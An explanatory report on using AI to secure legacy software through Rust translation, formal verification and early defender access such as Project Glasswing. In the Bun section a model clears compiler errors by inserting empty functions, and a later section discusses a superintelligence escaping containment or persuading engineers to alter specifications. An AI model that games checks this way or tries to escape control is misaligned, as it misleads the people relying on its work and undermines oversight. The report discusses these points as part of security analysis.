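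Canonical, the company behind the Linux-based system Ubuntu, is even more cautious. It is developing a C-to-Rust translator with the University of Bristol and will treat the output as untrusted until checks show that it behaves like the original code, according to ETN's *Tekoäly muuntaa Ubuntun koodin Rustiksi*. The work is a three-year PhD project, according to Slashdot's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (2026), so it may produce little of practical use before the Great Refactor's deadline.

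### The Bun port

The best-documented large port is of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and that people download over 22 million times a month. Bun was written in Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of fixing memory bugs one at a time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he moved 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The AI use would have cost an ordinary customer about $165,000. He guesses that the job would otherwise have taken three engineers a year, and that in practice nobody would have done it.

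Sumner spent three hours working out rules for the translation with the model and tried them on three files. He then ran about 64 copies of the model at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. As in Intel's experiment, the model removed some of these errors by putting in empty functions, until Sumner changed the instructions for the reviewing copies. He merged the new code once it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on some systems.

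The port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. Most of these regressions came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a necessary step was lost because it was inside a check, and Rust leaves its version of that check out of the copy that users receive. Another regression came from a temporary number that the model left in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Large projects reached the new limit and triggered an old bug that the port had copied from the Zig code, but Rust stopped the program before it could write outside its memory.

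About 4% of the new code is in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C and C++ libraries. Sumner expects the share to fall but never to reach zero, because Bun will keep using those libraries. The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2–5% faster in his tests.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model he used, so he has reason to present the port favourably. But Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and found the Rust version of Bun inside, so it does run on many machines. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely writes that anyone repeating the port would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI without knowing how well it will work. The neglected libraries that the Great Refactor aims to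 reach often have none of these.

Bun's port cost about 31 cents a line in AI use. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million, six times what Bradley and Sastry budgeted. At the 2 cents a line Intel spent on the larger program, the total would be $2 million, which is within their budget, but nobody had tested the resulting translation. AI prices may fall, but that is as much a reason to wait as to set a smaller budget.

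### New code and old code in Android

Google's experience with Android is the best evidence that Rust reduces memory flaws in practice. Google found 223 of these flaws in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). They made up 76% of Android vulnerabilities at the start of the decline, according to IFP, and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

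Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also reports that Google's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Google had found one in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. One vulnerability is too few to give a reliable rate, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if another 99 were undiscovered, the Rust code would have 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the rate in the older code.

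The one flaw was in an unsafe block of an image decoder, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory manager would also have stopped an attack, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, so an overrun causes a crash. About 4% of Android's Rust is unsafe, the same share as in Bun. Vander Stoep concludes that unsafe Rust has fewer flaws than ordinary C, perhaps because programmers keep it small and reviewers check it more closely.

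Google achieved the decline mainly by writing new code in Rust and left most of the old code alone. Reviewers also spent about 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ ones, and Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

This weakens the case for the Great Refactor. If most memory flaws come from recent code, because people have already found many of those in old code, then a company gets most of the benefit by changing how it writes new code. A mass rewrite would spend money where it helps least. But Google could count only the flaws somebody had found, mostly before AI made searching easier. Depthfirst's agent found flaws in FFmpeg that people had missed since 2003, so old code may be less safe than its record suggests. FFmpeg also reads files from untrusted sources. Google made an exception for this kind of code in Chromium, the basis of its browser,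 and replaced its PNG, web font and JSON parsers with Rust versions. Rewriting such code first, and other old code later, fits both the Android record and the newer results from AI.

### Living with the new code

Rewritten code has new bugs, though usually of a different kind. Ubuntu has moved basic commands, such as those for copying and deleting files, to Rust. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's Rust tools, none about memory. That supports the claim that Rust removes memory flaws, but 44 advisories is a lot for tools replacing C versions that had been used and repaired for decades. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, is open to Rust but also says it won't fix logic errors.

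Porting old code preserves more of the experience built into it than starting afresh would. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou explains that old code contains years of fixes for problems that only appeared in use, and that a translator who keeps the behaviour and the tests keeps most of those fixes. He ported his company's tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, with an AI model writing most of the code.

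Danjou can roughly follow the result but could not write it himself. That may be acceptable for a company's own tool, but it is more worrying for a library inside thousands of products, whose maintainer might have to judge an urgent patch in a language they barely know. A translator can reduce the problem by staying close to the original. Sumner says that anyone who understood Bun's Zig can understand its Rust. The drawback is that the translated code does not use Rust well. Root.cz's *Prohlížeč Ladybird plánuje přejít z C++ na Rust, práce urychlují AI systémy* reports that the developers of the browser Ladybird used AI to port about 25,000 lines from C++ and admit that the result still reads like C++. They plan to improve it gradually, which again takes people who know Rust.

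Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that such people are in short supply. Their budget pays for grants to maintainers and for five specialists to help projects switch. If volunteers refuse the translated libraries, the organisation will have to maintain them itself, but it is supposed to close after five years. Rust's own maintainers have a related problem. *Funding team progress update* (Matsakis, 2026) describes a new "Maintainer in Residence" programme meant to give them stable long-term support. In August 2026 Matsakis's team was still settling how it would work.

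Users may also keep the old version, which Bradley and Sastry list as one of their plan's main limits. They would ask the groups that assemble Linux systems to adopt the new libraries, so that users get them in an ordinary update, as Ubuntu users get the Rust commands. This works best if the replacement accepts the same calls as the original. Intel's wrappers make that possible, but they often need unsafe code, which makes the library less safe. Removing them breaks compatibility with programs that expect the C version.

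Some machines would gain little even from a perfect translation. Software that controls hardware directly cannot be written entirely in safe Rust, and Arvinte and Cornelius note that some simple devices may not support the Rust compiler. Old industrial controllers and medical equipment are likely to have both problems.

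## The case for systems proved secure

Rust prevents memory errors but not logic errors such as the one behind Log4Shell. Advocates of formal verification want to rule out both by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

The case for systems proved secure rests on how capable attackers may become. Today a flaw can sit harmlessly in a program for decades because nobody notices it. An attacker far better than any human expert would find it, and a program with one serious flaw would then be little safer than a program with a hundred. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues this forcefully. Mozilla had just used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a month, more than in the previous 15 months. Galois finds this alarming because attackers could use the same models on software that nobody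 has cleaned up. It expects defenders to lose any race to find flaws, and calls proof "the last patch you need". Galois sells verification, so it has reason to play down the alternatives.

### A small proof

The C program that displayed letters from the word HELLO went wrong when a visitor asked for more than five. One extra line repairs it:

```c
char greeting[5] = "HELLO";
if (n > 5) n = 5;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
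    putchar(greeting[i]);
```

A tester could type 5, 10 and 1,000 and see that the password stays hidden. But `n` can usually take about four billion values, and a larger program has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Verification starts instead with a specification, a precise statement of what must be true. C numbers the five letters from 0 to 4, so the specification could be that, for every value of `n`, each position `i` the program reads satisfies 0 ≤ `i` ≤ 4.

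The proof has three steps:

1. After the second line, n ≤ 5. If the visitor typed more than 5, the program has just replaced it with 5. Otherwise it was at most 5 already.
2. The position i starts at 0 and only goes up, so i ≥ 0.
3. The program reads a letter only while i < n. With step 1 this gives i < 5, and i is a whole number, so i ≤ 4.

These steps cover all four billion values at once. Without the extra line, step 1 fails, and whoever is attempting the proof finds the bug.

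Proofs about real programs are too long for human readers to check reliably, so people write them in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, which lets a program called a proof checker confirm every step. The checker cannot determine whether the specification is sensible. For example, a program that displayed nothing would meet the specification above, so the specification's author would also have to state which letters should appear.

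### The seL4 microkernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel that Australian researchers first proved correct in 2009. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine, so an attacker who takes it over usually controls everything else. The Linux kernel has many millions of lines of code, whereas seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the jobs that need full control, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Everything else runs outside it, with less control over the machine.

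The researchers proved that the seL4 kernel's C code does what its specification describes for every possible request from a program, so no request can make the kernel overrun its memory or crash. They later proved that if engineers set the system up correctly, one program cannot read or change another's data without permission. For some processors, they also checked the compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

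These proofs assume that the hardware works as described, as do some short pieces of code that start the machine and control the processor directly. The proofs do not rule out every timing leak, in which a program learns a secret by measuring how long another program takes.

The original work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day per line of code. At the same rate, FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines would take almost 3,500 person-years. This estimate is somewhat too high, since part of the original effort went into tools that others can reuse, but the amount of work required explains why almost nobody followed the example.

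DARPA tried seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put its software into separate compartments on top of seL4. In 2015 DARPA gave a red team (specialists who attack a system to test it) six weeks and control of the compartment with the camera. The team could not get from there to the flight controls.

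The result fits the proof that a program in one compartment cannot reach another without permission. It is weaker evidence about future attackers, because one team failed in six weeks with the tools of 2015, whereas a defender today has to consider thousands of AI agents that never tire. The trial also did not show that the camera software was secure. The engineers assumed it was not, and protected the helicopter from it.

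### Limiting what a break-in can reach

That design uses capability security. On most computers, a program can do nearly anything its user is allowed to do, so a picture viewer can read the user's tax records and send them abroad. In a capability system, a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability for it, which is an unforgeable token that identifies the object and the permitted actions, for example "read this file". seL4 controls access this way.

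Suppose the image library from the earlier example held just two capabilities, one to read the picture file and one to write to the part of memory where the picture goes. An attacker who took over the library could display the wrong picture but could not open another file or contact another computer. Capabilities could also have limited the damage from Log4Shell. A logging library needs to write to a log, and without a capability to open network connections, the attacker's look-up would have failed.

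Somebody must decide which permissions each component needs, and programmers in a hurry tend to grant too many. Some components also need wide access to do their work. A hospital's backup program has to read all patients' records, so an attacker who takes it over can read them too.

CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International developed, applies the same idea inside the processor. In ordinary C, a program refers to a piece of memory by its address, which is a plain number, and nothing stops the program from adding one and reading the next place. A CHERI processor attaches limits and permissions to each address and checks them at every use. In the faulty version of the greeting program, the address of HELLO would have a limit of five places, so the processor would stop the program when it tried to read a sixth, before TULIP appeared. The processor also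 keeps a hidden mark on each valid address and removes it if a program tampers with the limits.

Existing C programs usually need recompiling and some changes, but not the complete rewrite that Rust requires. CHERI can also protect code that controls hardware directly. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) claims that CHERIoT, a version for small devices, reliably stops over two thirds of memory vulnerabilities. lowRISC develops the processor that version is based on, so the claim is partly about its own product.

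If the processor contains a mistake, its checks may be worthless. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge therefore proved that the design of one CHERIoT processor performs the memory operations its specification requires, for any stream of instructions. But owners must buy new chips to use CHERI, so a water plant with a twenty-year-old controller gets no benefit until it replaces the controller.

### Machine-written proofs

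The cost of verification was mostly the wages of the few people who could write proofs, and AI has begun to do that work. Kleppmann (2025), in the blog post *Prediction*, explained that the job suits language models because their false steps do no harm. The proof checker rejects a false step and the model tries again. He expected verification to become much cheaper, and said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

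Progress since then has been quick. In Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (March 2026) describes agents that wrote over 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, mainly under one person's supervision. The material came from a standard textbook, so the agents had good explanations to work from.

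Mathematics allows a rough comparison between AI and human effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that people took six years to write a machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a famous result in algebra. Agents running an unreleased Claude model wrote one for Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The agents had Andrew Wiles's proof to follow, but nobody has written a comparable proof for most old software.

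Even for small programming exercises, it can be difficult to tell whether a specification is the right one. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of problems in which a model must write code together with a specification and proof. Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, but only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own check, so the success rate depends on which specifications are counted.

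Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest test on software in actual use. In October 2026, the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies its models' dangerous abilities, and the verification firm Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source code (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

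Someone still had to specify what the libraries should do. As a short cut, the team used OSS-Fuzz's existing fuzz tests, which try to make each library crash. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that the library would not fail on any input of the kind the test describes, then wrote a proof, which the checker Rocq confirmed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, and run to about 180 million lines, typically 600,000 for a single proof. They are too long for a person to read, but nobody needs to read them if the checker is sound.

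When a proof failed, the code often had a bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs, fixed them and proved the corrected versions. One bug in an image decoder appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of automated testing had missed it. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, similarly reports in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that proofs exposed bugs in its own code that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked when it simply reviewed the code.

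Anthropic's proofs establish much less than seL4's, however. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires. Most of Anthropic's proofs concern failures such as crashes, so a library could pass and still give a wrong answer. They also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors and would need separate proofs. Anthropic warns that verified software can still have bugs. It also expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce the cost of verification considerably, which suggests that the cost is still high.

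Even so, a method that had mostly produced a few showpieces has now been used on more than a hundred ordinary libraries. Several start-ups hope to go further, including &Truth, co-founded by the Stanford professor Clark Barrett. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that such companies want to verify in hours or days what takes experts years.

### Growing a secure system inside the old one

Inexpensive proofs would not be enough to bring verified software into use. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification is rare: the tools may not exist, using them is expensive, and people may not adopt the result. A proof about a program requires an exact mathematical account of what its programming language means, and old languages that are still common, such as COBOL, may lack one. AI could help write these accounts and reduce the expense, but it would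 help less where a company sees no reason to replace a working system.

Proofs also need upkeep. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the newest version of the proving tool could no longer confirm this. The repairs would have taken several days, and he put them off for years before giving the job to an AI agent. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which makes such tools, but he is open about maintenance that their buyers might not expect.

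Miller, Peterson and Duettmann doubted that even a crisis would make companies adopt secure designs, and proposed a gradual route instead, which they call a "genetic takeover", a term from biology. A secure system would grow inside the existing one, work alongside it, and slowly improve until it made the old one obsolete. Personal computers spread this way, first complementing older machines and later displacing them.

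The Little Bird shows what a first stage could look like. Its engineers put a small verified kernel underneath the other software, kept ordinary programs in compartments, and gave most of their attention to the parts that keep the helicopter in the air, so they did not have to verify everything. A hospital could similarly place a small verified computer between an old scanner and the network that lets through only correctly formed images. The scanner would still have its flaws, but fewer attackers could reach them.

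For secure systems to keep replacing older ones, users need reasons to prefer them before suffering an attack. Category Labs mentions one such reason, which is that its proofs also revealed ways to make its software faster. The plan's main weakness is that replacement may be too slow. Personal computers took decades to displace earlier machines, and people who expect transformative AI within a few years do not think they have that long. The plan fits their timetable only if they start with a short list of essential systems.

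*Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes a more immediate step for policymakers, a series of technical meetings in cycles of four to six weeks. The proposal follows discussions with more than two dozen experts. Practitioners from different sectors would examine AI's current ability to analyse code and review the findings of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak and similar programmes. Each cycle should produce concrete guidance for infrastructure operators who want to start using AI to assess their software.

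The short cycles make sense when models improve as fast as AISI has measured, because last year's advice may already be wrong. Meetings are also cheap, and a water company with no security researchers cannot work out for itself which tools to trust. But an operator that learns from an excellent assessment that its controllers are unsafe may still have no money to replace them.

### What lies outside a proof

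Specifications can be wrong. Suppose the author of the greeting program forgot that C counts from zero, and allowed positions from 0 to 5. A program that caps n at 6 would meet this specification, and the checker would accept the proof. A visitor who typed 6 would see HELLOT, and the T belongs to the password.

Vaishnavi Sundararajan, who works on formal verification at IIT Delhi, calls the general difficulty the "intent capture" problem. A developer has to judge whether the mathematics expresses what people wanted, which is hard to automate. An experiment described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) supports her, because the model tested was far better at reasoning about the rules code should obey than at guessing them. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known logic bugs by reasoning informally about whether code was correct.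 It found 8 from the code alone, and all 21 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey.

Defenders of verification reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the program, so people can examine it closely. Some rules, such as the rule that a program must never read outside its own memory, also suit almost every program, so specialists need to get them right only once. This is a good answer for memory mistakes and crashes, but it works less well for a rule such as "only the patient's own doctors may open this record", because somebody has to say who counts as the patient's doctor during an emergency or a holiday.

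Attackers can also look for parts of a system that the proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Claude helped test a verified program 105 million times. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but found two bugs just outside what the proofs covered. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), by the security firm Symbolic Software, reports five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. The two firms are in an angry dispute, so neither account is neutral. Still, a customer who sees a product labelled "verified" may not know which parts were verified.

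The checker could also contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short false proof that Lean accepted. The proof used an optional feature that makes users trust Lean's compiler as well as its small core, and Lean's developers responded quickly. Using several independent checkers makes such tricks harder. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written Lean's core in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

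Hardware is harder to secure. In the same series of tests on Claude, Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's basic software before letting it run. The flaw could have let unchecked software through. Even when a chip's design is proven secure, the owner must trust that the factory built that design and added nothing. One proposed defence uses chips whose circuits the owner sets after manufacture, with a different random layout for each chip, so that a saboteur cannot know where to place a trapdoor. This costs far more than building an ordinary chip.

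The proof also doesn't cover what people do. An employee with permission to pay invoices can pay a false one even when the software works exactly as specified. Capabilities limit how much one deceived employee can give away, but they don't block a mistaken instruction that the employee is permitted to give.

### Superintelligent attackers

Some AI safety researchers think that all of this misses the greatest danger. They distinguish security against a nosy relative, against a major government, and against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They believe the last is unobtainable, and that anyone who did achieve it could not be sure they had. On this view, it is best to avoid ever facing such an opponent, either by building a superintelligence that would not try to attack or by not building one. Funding proofs might even do harm if it persuaded developers that they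 could safely contain a hostile system.

The argument is strongest against claims of certainty. Every proof relies on a description of the physical world, and a sufficiently clever attacker might find where that description is wrong, as people already have. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch if it repeatedly read nearby memory. This was possible because of an electrical effect that designers of secure software had not taken into account. A superintelligence could presumably find more such effects, and it could also try to persuade an engineer to change the specification.

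But intelligence does not help an attacker break what the proof covers. If the processor works as described, no value of n makes the repaired greeting program read the password. The attacker has to attack the hardware, the people or the specification instead, so defenders can concentrate on guarding those.

Proofs are also useful against attackers who are not superintelligent. Criminals with last year's open-weight model, or a government with thousands of copies of this year's best model, could do great damage long before anyone builds a superintelligence, if anyone ever does. Developers who want to study a powerful AI before they trust it need computers that it cannot easily take over, so verified systems are useful even to people whose main hope is to build well-behaved AI.

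## The case for giving defenders the strongest AI first

Most old software will not be rewritten or proved correct for years, because both take a lot of work. A quicker plan keeps the existing code and uses the newest AI to find and repair its worst flaws. Supporters of this plan want defender-first access, where a developer releases a new model's strongest cyber capabilities to vetted defenders before anyone else.

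The plan relies on the developer controlling who can use its model, which lasts only until somebody steals the model or trains another as good. If the image library's maintainer learns of the missing check in that time and releases a patch, an attacker who later runs an equally good model on the new version won't find the flaw there. For the plan to work, defenders must find, confirm and fix the flaw, and install the fix, before attackers get such a model. Installing the fix is often the slowest step, as Log4j showed, but it can't begin until a fix exists.

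### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the first large test of whether AI could both find and fix flaws. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. A system earned points for finding a flaw and for submitting a patch that removed it and left the program working. According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

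The totals combine all seven systems, so anyone using only one would probably have found fewer flaws. The contest also left out two kinds of work. Nobody had to check whether a report about a planted flaw was a false alarm, because the organisers knew where those flaws were. Automatic tests decided whether a patch worked, whereas in practice a maintainer has to accept the patch and look after the code for years. Both kinds of work mattered a great deal when Anthropic tried the same idea on software in use.

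### From scan to patch

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners searched their own code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of the results.

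Suppose one of those scans reaches the invented image library. The model detects the missing check and produces a picture that makes the library crash. Anthropic calls this a candidate, meaning a distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. One of six outside security firms then reproduces the crash and independently judges how serious the flaw is. If the flaw is real, the firm or Anthropic looks for an existing fix and sends the maintainer a private report. The details normally become public 90 days later or about 45 days after a patch is released, whichever comes first. Triage and patching proceed as for any other report.

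Far fewer flaws reach the end of this process than enter it:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Coopersmith (2026) relayed the May figures for reports and patches to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). As of May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports had gone to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, because those maintainers had asked to see everything. As of November, 3,225 of 5,087 reports had gone out without that check.

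The model finds candidate flaws much faster than people can check them. By May, it had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved that rating, so the model often overstates severity. By November, the firms had reviewed only 17% of all candidates. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and admits that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws that they have not had the capacity to report.

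Maintainers are short of time too. Several told Anthropic that they could not keep up, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, but only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported by then had a patch. An average over those 75 would leave out the flaws still waiting for one, so the typical time is probably much longer.

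Between May and November, there were about 91 new candidates, 21 reports and 3 patches a day on average. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that were still open in November, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the unchecked reports will turn out to be wrong and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Still, the backlog is growing, and a model that is better at finding flaws would make it grow faster.

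One detail in the May figures favours the plan. Maintainers had patched 14% of the reported flaws rated high or critical and only 2% of the rest. They seem to fix the worst flaws first, as the plan's supporters hope, so the number of patches may understate how much safer the software has become. One early patch was for wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. Mythos Preview had found a way to forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a bank's website, so a criminal could have run a fake site that looked genuine.

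### What the partners found

Companies that scanned their own software got faster results. Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

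Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source volunteers patched few. Anthropic says this is largely because a company that finds a flaw in its own product does not have to convince a stranger that the flaw is real, and already employs people who can fix it. The customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so defenders can get some of the benefit of AI without early access if they have staff to act on what it finds.

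Software updates give some outside evidence that companies are fixing more vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft's July 2026 security update covered 622 vulnerabilities, a record. Anthropic noted in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, another partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual. These totals can include flaws that people found without AI, so they only roughly indicate how much the models contributed.

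In October, Anthropic announced a far larger number, at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities that the partners had found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. About a quarter of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. The 129,000 comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

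Both the survey figure and the estimate deserve caution. The partners were reporting on their own software and may have used different standards for what counted as verified. If those with the most to report were the most likely to answer, scaling up from their answers would exaggerate the total. Outsiders also cannot check the total. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find flaws in their own products and quietly patch them, those flaws never appear in Anthropic's public records. The 129,000 figure also counts flaws found, and the open-source figures show how much the number fixed can differ.

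### Doubts about the data

Some security specialists also distrust the published figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026), who has written about computer security for decades, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and thought something was fishy about the data. He found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. He also rejected the widespread belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

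Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still within their 90 days, some patches had probably escaped its notice, and the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded. The first explanation is now much weaker, because the 90 days had run out by late August for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches released by November had gone to those flaws, about three in five would still have had no known patch. Overload is probably a large part of the reason, along with reports that maintainers did not think were worth acting on.

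Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint about missing details. It keeps a public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the ledger shows only a date and a hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. After that, the ledger also shows the flaw's status, severity ratings and date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. Any change to the description would change the hash, so once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it has not altered them. But a hash cannot show that a secret flaw is real or serious, so readers must still take most of the entries on trust.

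Schneier's post gave no evidence about how Mythos compares with other models, but Depthfirst's search of FFmpeg, which cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's, suggests he may be right. Mythos Preview did lead AISI's tests in April, but those tests measured how well models take over a network, which involves much more than finding flaws in code. If other models can find many of the same flaws, both defenders and attackers have more tools to choose from, and early access to one model gives defenders less of a head start.

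In the harshest assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes. He found that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. VulnCheck has a commercial interest of its own because, as Cornelißen notes, it sells data on vulnerabilities.

Cornelißen compared the two sets of figures and found that they disagree on fixes because they count them differently. Garrity counted the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed, but it is only one-eighth of those reported.

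The ledger marks some 1,650 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. The duplicates reduce the number of distinct flaws and suggest careless bookkeeping. Garrity also stresses them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending, but they are not evidence of that.

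His objection to the claim that 94.2% of findings are real is stronger. The outside firms reviewed only about one in six findings and prioritised the most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The figure also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer sees no need to fix, and an overloaded maintainer would find neither kind of report useful.

Maintainers' experience varies widely. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast range of products. Of 34 Anthropic reports made public by November, he judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, while the other nine were awaiting a verdict, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By contrast, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation calls the reports as good as those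 from people and sometimes better, especially when they come with a working exploit that an engineer can try at once, in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

Professional testers also judged an early version of Anthropic's scanner favourably. They rejected only one of 97 findings rated high or critical across 48 projects, though 11 duplicated known issues or other findings. Stenberg's reports all came from curl, which people have searched unusually thoroughly, so they may not be typical. But he knows which inputs an attacker could control in curl, something an outside tester can easily misjudge. Anthropic accepts that its reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against, according to Help Net Security.

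It is also unclear how many of these flaws attackers would have used. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two, or 0.45%. Bradley and Sastry assumed a similar rate, 0.5%, for all vulnerabilities when they estimated the savings from rewriting code. So far, the flaws do not look unusually dangerous, but two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and finding flaws early is meant to prevent their exploitation.

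### How long the head start lasts

The value of early access depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for open-weight models holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The date could be later, because AISI warns that open models may not repeat the newest leaps.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Some could release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI needed much less time. Its GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated company network in May, a month after Mythos Preview first did. A rival's closed model does not immediately help criminals, but it means no single company can decide how long defenders' head start will last.

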